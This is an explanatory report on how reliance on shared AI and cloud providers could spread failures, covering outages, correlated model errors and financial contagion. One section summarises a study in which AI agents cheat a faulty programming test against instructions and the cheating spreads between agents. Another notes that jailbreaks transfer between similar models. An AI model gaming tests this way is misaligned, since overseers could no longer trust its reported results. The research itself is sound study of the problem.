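Other cases show users moving between providers, but they don't show an outage at one provider causing another to fail. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* describes a surge in searches for alternatives during a ChatGPT outage of over ten hours, but doesn't report that any rivals failed. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Claude failed for part of a morning while people were leaving ChatGPT in a political boycott. ChatGPT was working at the time, so the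 cause was people choosing to switch rather than a ChatGPT outage.

Business customers could have a larger effect on rival providers because their software can send far more requests than a person typing. But as Ticong points out, an application tied to one provider's API switches automatically only if its developers have prepared for it. Unprepared businesses therefore lose service instead of sending a sudden rush of requests to rivals. None of these accounts includes minute-by-minute traffic figures from the AI providers, which would show how much work moves during an outage.

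### Small changes that spread everywhere

Some of the largest recent outages began with a routine change that automated systems spread before anyone noticed the mistake. On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud services in northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services use. Amazon's report on the event describes a fault in the software that maintains the database's internet address:

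1. Two copies of a program were updating the address at the same time. The first was unusually slow and overwrote a newer set of instructions with an old one.
2. The second copy deleted the old instructions as out of date, which left the address blank.
3. Software that looked up the database found nothing, so the services that needed it began to fail.
4. Engineers restored the address within three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers had lost track of many of its machines, and it became overloaded while trying to reconnect to them all.

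Amazon needed more than fourteen hours to restore everything. Correcting the original mistake did not end the later failures because they had a separate cause. IEEE ComSoc reports more than 315,000 US complaints. Nine days later, an outage of a Microsoft service that directs web traffic led to nearly 96,000.

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and speeds them up, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query that helps identify automated visitors ("bots") to return duplicate entries. A file built from the results doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to machines across the network. The oversized file crashed the software that handles traffic, a spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025). Cloudflare took almost six hours to fix the problem completely.

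The Cloudflare outage cut off access to ChatGPT, X, and the websites of New Jersey's transit authority and the main US energy regulator. OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025) also lists Shopify, Dropbox, Coinbase and the credit rating agency Moody's. OpenAI's models may have been working normally even though users could not reach ChatGPT. Switching to a second chatbot would not have helped if it also relied on Cloudflare.

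A change inside an AI provider can have the same effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI describes a 40-minute ChatGPT outage in which a new routing setting overloaded a small part of its capacity with traffic, although the company had more elsewhere. Engineers ended the outage by reversing the change.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it did not fix the computers that had already installed it, because they crashed whenever they started and could not download the correction. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta took days to recover.

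The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10–20%. This was a heavy loss for those companies but not an economic cascade, as it equals less than 0.02% of a year's US economic output. The full cost was higher because the estimate leaves out smaller firms and other countries.

### The failures of November 2026

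Another series of failures began on 11 or 12 November 2026, when Microsoft 365 went down. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports that more than 450 million users could not send or receive email. On Friday 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States, and the personnel software company Workday had an outage. The following Monday, Chase's banking services and United Airlines' tools for communicating with pilots failed. On Tuesday, Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network had outages.

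Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft attributed its outage to a failure during a server upgrade and said AI was not the cause.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. AI tools are finding large numbers of security flaws, and organisations are rushing to install fixes (patches) before criminals can exploit them. A patch that has had little testing is more likely to break something. If many organisations are rushing at once, several could have outages in the same week without sharing a supplier. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

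That one case doesn't show that patching caused the cluster. A former White House security adviser told McMillan that the FAA's systems were already known to be old. Outages are also common enough that several large ones will sometimes fall close together by chance. A better test would compare the share of outages that follow a security patch now with the share before AI tools began finding so many flaws.

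### Damage that engineers cannot reverse

Military attacks can damage data centres, unlike bad settings and faulty updates. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a review of internet disruptions in the first quarter of 2026, reports that military action affected large cloud providers' infrastructure in the Middle East and describes that quarter's drone strikes on cloud infrastructure as unprecedented.

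A cloud provider usually protects its customers by spreading their work over several data centres in one region. This works well against a fire or a broken cooling system, which normally affects one building, but a war can threaten every building in the region at once. Customers then need a copy of their data in another region, and the provider needs spare machines there. Rebuilding a data centre also takes far longer than reversing a faulty setting, so recovery from an attack on a major data centre could take much longer than the usual few hours.

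### Resilience or shallow dependence?

Most of these outages ended within hours, and none caused failures that spread through an economy. Organisations may have coped because they had good fallbacks, or because they used AI mainly for work that could wait a few hours. If the second explanation is right, the same outage would do more harm once they used AI for urgent work.

Wu provides some evidence for the second explanation from cryptocurrency trading. Traders write programs that profit from price differences between exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that records both the release of a new program and the trades it makes. On the day of an eight-hour outage at an AI provider, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later, then rose to 123% the day after that as traders finished delayed work. Over the four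 days, releases were still about 15% below normal.

Programs already in use kept running during outages, and the number of trades exploiting these price differences was 99% of normal. These traders evidently relied on AI to write their software but not to run it. Wu notes that the programs have to act within milliseconds, while a request to a cloud-based model takes seconds, so they could not have used one for each trade. But a card payment allows just enough time to query a model, so a bank could come to depend on one for each payment.

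Kharazian's spending figures support the same conclusion, since most of the spending he could classify was on programming, which can usually wait. But spending on customer service is catching up, and some of that work is urgent, such as helping a customer whose card has stopped working.

The record is also too short to rule out rare disasters. If an economic cascade happened once every ten years on average, there would be an 83% chance of seeing none in the 22 months that Wu covers. In Watts's model, a network can absorb almost every failure and still be vulnerable to a general collapse.

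### Are shared services better than what they replaced?

In the first section's example, a hundred banks replaced their own fraud checks, each down 1% of the time, with a shared service that was down 0.1% of the time. Real AI providers have had downtime both above and below 0.1%. OpenAI's API was down 0.06% of the time in the 90 days to early September 2026, which would have made the banks' fraud checks much more reliable. Claude's API was down 0.95% of the time in the 90 days to late April. At that rate, each bank would have had almost as much downtime as before, and all the banks would have had it at the same time.

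However, the 1% figure for a bank's own system is only an assumption. Cloud and AI providers publish incident logs, while a company whose server room fails may not tell anyone outside. News reports therefore make shared services look worse by comparison. The failures of November 2026 show that organisations' own systems break down too. The FAA's network served one agency, but its failure still stopped flights across the country.

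To make a fair comparison, researchers would follow similar organisations before and after they moved a task to a shared provider, and record how long each lost service and how many lost it at the same time.

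## Do different AI models fail in the same way?

Customers of an AI service notice an outage within minutes, but they can take weeks to notice that a model has started making more mistakes. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its rented AI model catches 90% of the frauds. The provider then releases an update that catches only 80%. Missed frauds double from 100 to 200 a day, but the share of payments the bank approves rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so the bank may not find out until its customers read their statements and complain. If fifty banks rent the same model, a criminal who finds the gap at one of them can use it at the other 49.

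A model monoculture exists when many organisations make decisions with the same AI model or very similar ones. Banks that rent models from different providers can still be part of a monoculture if those models make the same mistakes.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In its model, two employers hire from the same group of candidates. Each employer can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking. The employers then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

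In a small example that follows these rules, there are three candidates, and the employers care only about hiring the best one. An employer's own judgement ranks that candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks the same candidate first 55% of the time, second 25% and third 20%. The other two candidates fill the remaining places at random.

| Who uses the algorithm | A's chance of hiring the best candidate | B's chance |
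|---|---|---|
| Neither employer | 41.25% | 41.25% |
| Only A | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

Each employer gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. If B relies on its own judgement, A's chance rises from 41.25% to 44.4%. If B already uses the algorithm, A's chance rises from 39.6% to 40%. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

The employer that chooses second bears the loss. When the first employer misses the best candidate, a second employer using its own judgement finds that person 65% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second has to take the next person on a list that ranked the wrong candidate first, and that person is the best candidate only 56% of the time.

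Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the employer choosing second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The harm is small in their examples, about 4% in one of them. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the employers, both employers gain from using it, and for some kinds of ranking error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

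### Programs that were supposed to fail separately

The employers' own judgements are valuable in this example because their mistakes are independent. Software engineers hoped to get the same benefit by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

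Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification without communicating. Researchers ran every program on a million random cases. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

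*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI models from several companies as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program good enough to enter the main test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools that the researchers could compare, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

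The specification required the smallest circle that covers three points, but many programs made the most common mistake, which was to calculate the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be enormous if the points lie almost in a line.

Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures without voting, so voting helped much less with the mistakes they shared.

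### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared AI models using two public collections of exam results. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they chose at random |
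|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from the same company agreed slightly more than other pairs with similar accuracy, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, so a customer would have learned almost nothing by using one to check the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two.

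Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong options tempt both people and models. Also, when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake, which makes accurate models look more alike than they are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where 15 small models estimated quantities. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers in the key changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

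Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, set a stricter standard for chance agreement by measuring, for each question, how often other models that got it wrong had chosen the same answer. To predict which of 38 models would share mistakes, they compressed pairs of the models' answers to everyday prompts, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Models whose answers had less in common by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated exams. When groups of five models voted on answers, groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

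Different models also often fail in the same way on professional tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *ClinEdge* (2026), all seven AI systems failed 11 of 32 real medical cases, and none expressed any doubt about a case it failed. Those cases were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate is a poor guide to performance on ordinary patients. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

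### When every model is wrong

Comparing models two at a time can understate the chance that they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Multiple-choice exams can hide such failures, because at least one of 67 models is likely to pick the right letter by luck. When the models had to write out answers to graduate-level science questions, they all got the same 12.7% wrong.

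Choosing models from different families, meaning different lines of related models, is a common precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

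*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one of their tests, which read the models' internal signals instead of their written answers, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, this would reduce the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce that share to 4.2%. The effect was weaker still in Gorbett and colleagues' own results, where mixing families reduced shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the signals and increased them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

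Newer models also seem to be more alike than older ones. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had models pick out sentences from documents and compared their choices with those of human readers. With the overlap expected by chance subtracted, the agreement score was 0.056 for two models from 2024, 0.178 for two from 2026, and about 0.04 for two human readers. The score measures agreement about what matters in a text, where there is no right answer, so it can't show that the newer models share more mistakes.

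### Why models resemble one another

AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that changing vendors therefore usually doesn't remove this shared source of error. If many websites repeat a misconception, for example, models from several companies may learn it.

The companies also use similar methods. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to give answers that people prefer, a stage called post-training. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that post-training is the most consistently reported cause of a model's answers becoming less varied. That research concerns variety within one model, and post-training would make different models more alike only if their developers also reward the same kinds of answer.

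A third cause is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. Developers can use it to catch up with a rival cheaply, but the new model may learn the rival's habits too. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) found that after a model was trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, its use of software tools became more like Claude's and slightly less like DeepSeek R1's. However, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distilled models did not adopt the structure of their teacher's reasoning. A distilled model may therefore share some of its teacher's mistakes and also make new ones.

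Models could also share a larger proportion of their mistakes without copying one another. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes that progress removes mistakes unique to each model faster than mistakes that models have in common. Total mistakes can then fall while those that remain become more alike. This would help explain why Kim and colleagues found the most agreement among the most accurate models.

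### Faults that reach everyone at once

When a provider changes a model, all its customers can start getting the same new errors on the same day. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 was obvious because it crashed computers, but a model update that makes fraud checks slightly worse could go unnoticed. Customers can often keep using the old version while they test the new one, but they have to switch when the provider retires the old version.

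A jailbreak, which is a request worded to get past a model's safety rules, can also work on models from several providers. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), jailbreaks transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations, including a distilled model and the "teacher" model it was trained to imitate. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of AI agents, dividing the agents into separate groups can limit how far problems spread, but reducing the damage from a fault in the AI model they share requires preventing the fault or ending the shared dependence.

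### Cheating that passes between agents

Mistakes can also spread because agents read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty automatic test, which correct code failed. The only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

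When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where they could read a record of their teammates' code, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the tests had accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the share of agents who cheated after seeing them fell, but only to 34%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%.

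This contagion had limits in the experiments. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Agents also have to see each other's work to copy it, so the behaviour could spread among agents in one bank that share a record of past decisions, but not between two banks whose agents never see each other's work.

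### Different users, and repairs that reach everyone

Models still differ in ways that matter. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates were consistent with one another and found no common direction in their errors, which suggests that the errors came from each model's own training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. Similar wording can also make models seem more alike than they are. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) argues that AI has made the text of computer programs more alike, but not necessarily the ideas behind them.

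Customers of the same model also give it different instructions and data. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying by one OpenAI model from 86% to 44%. Two banks with different instructions and payment histories may therefore get different mistakes from the same model. The exam studies can't show how much this helps, because every model got the same questions.

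The evidence on monoculture in hiring is mixed. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, the employers made better hires with the newest models than with randomly chosen ones, because the newest models' greater accuracy outweighed the greater similarity of their errors.

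Raghavan himself has since defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden argue that it doesn't increase unemployment, because the number of jobs stays the same. In their simulation, a shared algorithm that averaged many independent assessments chose better candidates than employers using those assessments separately. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market can lose from shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. These arguments apply less well to fraud, because the number of frauds isn't fixed and criminals who find a model's mistake will exploit it repeatedly.

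Hedden and Raghavan's best argument for the bank is that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove, because every outcome can be traced to one ranking. The same could be true of a gap in a fraud check. If fifty banks rent one model, a complaint from any bank can lead to a repair for all fifty, whereas separate systems would each need their own repair.

But someone has to notice the gap first. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to test a model without an answer key, by asking it about a claim and its opposite. The bank could ask whether payment A is riskier than payment B, then whether B is riskier than A. A model that says yes both times must be wrong once. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed 30% to 78% of the mistakes that two models shared in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both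 models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent and the test could not distinguish them from correct ones.

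## How could the loss of an AI provider spread through finance?

A bank that loses its AI system can harm other banks, whereas a shop would harm mostly itself and its customers. Banks owe one another large sums every day and rely on incoming payments to make their own. If a bank that rents its fraud check from an AI provider holds back its payments during an outage, other banks run short of cash, even those that use no AI.

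The loss of an AI provider could spread through more than payments. Firms that use similar models might all sell assets or withdraw money at once, and investors might lose money on AI companies whose services they buy. How far the trouble would spread depends partly on how much work financial firms have handed to AI.

### What financial firms use AI for

In October 2026 two British financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published a survey of 196 firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve decisions about customers.

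Most of this AI isn't essential. In the 2024 survey, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). But firms increasingly get their highly material systems from outside suppliers, which provided 35% of them in 2024 and 53% by 2026. Suppliers' share of all AI systems rose less, from 33% to 39%. The regulators warn that the surveys covered different firms, so the true change may be smaller or larger.

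Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*.

Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, mostly with limited autonomy, according to a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Adoption seems to have grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) cites a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks in which very few used language models.

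Euro area banks use AI for fraud detection, marketing, chatbots and credit scoring, and mostly build their proprietary tools themselves, according to Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*. A tool built in-house may still send requests to another company's model or run on a cloud provider's servers.

Cecchetti and colleagues cite surveys by European regulators on how insurers and funds use AI. In 2024, half of the insurers that responded used AI in non-life insurance, such as car and home policies, and 24% used it in life insurance. Fund managers use it mainly to support decisions that people make. The few funds that advertise their use of AI have performed no better or worse than others.

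A high materiality rating doesn't measure how long a firm could manage without a system, which matters most in an outage. A credit-scoring model may be important to a bank's profits, but most loan applicants can wait a day for a decision, while fraud checks on card payments have to happen immediately.

### Old weaknesses that AI could worsen

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They took five known sources of financial crises and asked which features of AI could make each one worse.

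| Source of systemic risk | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank or fund promises to return money quickly but has put it into things it can't sell quickly | Someone finds a flaw in a widely used model, and customers rush to withdraw |
| Common exposure | The same event would hurt many firms | Firms that follow the same model make similar investments |
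| Interconnectedness | One firm's trouble reaches others through loans and services | A few AI providers become hubs |
| Lack of substitutes | Few suppliers offer a critical service | Models cost so much to build that few new providers appear |
| Leverage and procyclicality | Debt magnifies losses, and falling prices force sales that lower prices further | Models react alike and faster than people can step in |

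They list eleven existing features of AI, such as speed, opacity and the tendency to state falsehoods. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems contributes to all five sources of risk. Concentration among providers and similarity between models each contribute to four.

These counts don't measure danger. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a feature linked to two sources of risk could be worse than one linked to four. Their grid is a good checklist for a supervisor, but they support each link only with argument and don't estimate its probability or cost.

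The Financial Stability Board had made a similar list in 2024. Its main concerns, as summarised in BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), were dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and poor models and data. Cecchetti and colleagues drew on the Board's report when they made their own list, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if they had been made independently.

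### When a bank can't send payments

Banks make many of their payments with money they expect to receive the same day. Suppose Bank B starts the morning with $20 million, expects $100 million from Bank A and owes $90 million to Bank C. Normally it waits for A's money and then pays C in full. If A can't send anything, B can pay only $20 million, which leaves C $70 million short. If B fears that other banks will also fail to pay, it may keep its $20 million for an emergency, which economists call hoarding, and C is then $90 million short.

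*Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) estimates how far such a shortage would spread through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. Its method, a "pre-mortem", assumes that a cyberattack has succeeded and traces the consequences. The attacked bank can still receive payments but can't send any, so it drains cash from the other banks. A bank counts as impaired if its reserves fall unusually far below their normal level. The blog Money and Banking notes that such research often needs records of individual transactions, which are normally confidential.

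Eisenbach and colleagues found that knocking out any of the five busiest banks would impair an average of 31% of the rest of the network, and much more on some days. (The working paper, *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, had put the average at 38%.) If the other banks responded by hoarding cash, the missed payments could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily economic output, or about $200 billion for an economy that produces $30 trillion a year. Most of these payments could go through later, so the total isn't lost output, but a company that is paid late may be unable to pay its own staff or suppliers.

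Eisenbach and his co-authors also worked backwards from a large disruption to find small failures that could cause it. Interruptions at a group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each were enough. Small banks rarely fail together by chance, but they point out in the working paper that a shared supplier can connect otherwise unrelated banks. An AI provider could be such a supplier.

The study measures how missing payments spread, but it doesn't show that an AI outage would stop a bank from paying. Unlike the attacked bank, a bank that has lost its fraud check can still send payments, either unchecked or after a simpler check. Few firms let AI start payments. Delayed payments may also still go out the same day if an outage lasts only a few hours, and the disruptions in Wu's incident logs lasted 3.6 hours on average.

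The study may be too mild in another respect, because its main estimates assume that only one of the five most active banks is attacked. If several of them screened large payments with the same AI provider's model and had no fallback, losing that provider could stop them all from making those payments at once.

A bank might also cut itself off from an AI provider as a precaution. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms, just as an intrusion could. If attackers broke into an AI provider, a cautious bank would block its connection to the provider until someone showed that the connection was safe, even if the provider's models still worked.

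### When models withdraw together

A fund can collapse simply because its investors expect one another to leave. Suppose an investor who withdraws gets $1.00 a share. One who stays gets $1.10 if most others stay, but only $0.60 if most leave, because the fund has to sell its investments cheaply to pay them. Staying is worthwhile only if the chance that most others stay is above

(1.00 − 0.60) / (1.10 − 0.60) = 80%.

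Whether AI agents would run from such a fund may depend on how they learn. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of what each action earns, and in the simplest version it updates that estimate after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate).

The learning rate *α* is a number between 0 and 1. With an *α* of 0.2, a program that estimates a $1.10 return from staying lowers its estimate to $1.00 after the others leave once, and to $0.92 after they leave twice. Withdrawing now has the higher estimated return, so the program seldom stays again, and its estimate for staying may never recover even if staying has become safe. If the other investors use similar programs, they can all end up withdrawing from a healthy fund.

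Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared Q-learning agents with language models in a simulation. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. The language models, which reason from a description of the situation, were less prone to runs, but their choices varied and were hard to predict. Anand and colleagues conclude that the design of the AI is a source of instability, because agents with the same goal in the same environment produced very different outcomes.

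This is more reassuring about panics than about supervision, because a regulator can set limits for programs that reliably pull out too early, but it is harder to plan for agents that behave differently each time.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that replacing ordinary trading programs with language models made behaviour in a simulated financial market more uniform. Trading decisions also became more alike as the models improved. The models could make the market more stable, but that benefit disappeared when they shared the same information. If that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one made up entirely of uninformed traders. Language models may therefore make the same mistake about an asset's value even when their predictions of other investors' behaviour differ.

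Few real firms let models take such decisions alone. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater forbid AI to decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网. But 80% of the firms that completed the British survey use agents to support human decisions, and a hundred managers who read the same advice may make the same trade. Human approval slows a rush to make the same trade but may not prevent it. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that agents responding to similar information could increase price swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

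An outage could disturb a market even if no model sold anything. Managers who use a provider's model to value bonds might stop buying until service resumed, leaving fewer buyers for anyone who had to sell. The simulations tested only working models, so they don't estimate this effect.

### When the AI company runs short of money

An AI provider can also fail as a business. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, over twice as much as the year before. This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Most of these companies have other profitable businesses from which to repay their debts. An AI provider is in a weaker position if it has promised to buy computing power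 for years ahead while its customers can leave at any time.

If such a provider ran short of money, the trouble could spread in four steps:

1. The provider stops paying for some of the computing power it has ordered.
2. Its cloud providers, and the companies that built data centres for them, lose expected income, so their bonds and shares fall.
3. Funds and insurers that hold those bonds and shares lose money, and some have to sell other investments.
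4. Banks that lent to the funds, or that hold the same investments, lose money too.

Debt can force an investor with a modest loss to sell unrelated assets. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of investments and has borrowed half of that from a bank, the most the bank allows. A fifth of its investments are AI bonds, which lose half their value. The fund now has $90 million of investments and still owes $50 million. To bring the loan back down to half of its assets, it has to sell $10 million of investments and repay the bank. The AI bonds are now hard to sell, so it may sell government bonds instead, which lowers the value of those bonds for investors who never owned anything connected with AI.

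The bank that lent to this fund may also use the failing provider's model to check for fraud. It could then face losses on its loans in the same week that its fraud checks stop working. If its lending and technology staff keep separate lists of risks, neither list will show that both problems would happen together.

Investors also struggle to judge how strong the AI companies are. A cloud provider may invest $10 billion in an AI provider that spends the money on the cloud provider's servers. The cloud provider then records $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has yet paid. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. It says euro area banks' own exposure to AI investments is too small to matter much, but the banks could suffer through their close ties with funds and other non-banks.

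This account is weakest in assuming that a bankrupt provider would stop its service. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 and kept its network running. An AI provider's creditors would also have reason to keep its models available, as long as customers paid more than the models cost to run. They could save money by no longer training new models, which by Menlo's figures costs 59 cents per dollar of revenue. Customers would then be more likely to see higher prices and an ageing model than a sudden shutdown, and they would have time to leave.

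Calculating how often both losses would fall on the same bank requires matching banks' investments against their lists of AI suppliers. ECB researchers found that firms could share risks even when they used AI for different tasks, and called for better data on AI use, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

### What would absorb the shock?

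Finance has more protection against a sudden shortage of cash than most industries, because a central bank can lend to a sound bank that has temporarily run out of money. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver government bonds to buyers, although it still had to pay for the bonds it received. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the failure didn't spread to other banks.

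The same remedy would work for banks left short by an AI outage. If the central bank lent Bank B the missing $70 million, B could pay C in full and would have less reason to hoard. Some non-banks can also borrow in an emergency. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the Bank of England opened a lending facility for them in January 2025. But a central bank can replace only the missing cash, and the bank with the broken fraud check still has to decide which payments to let through.

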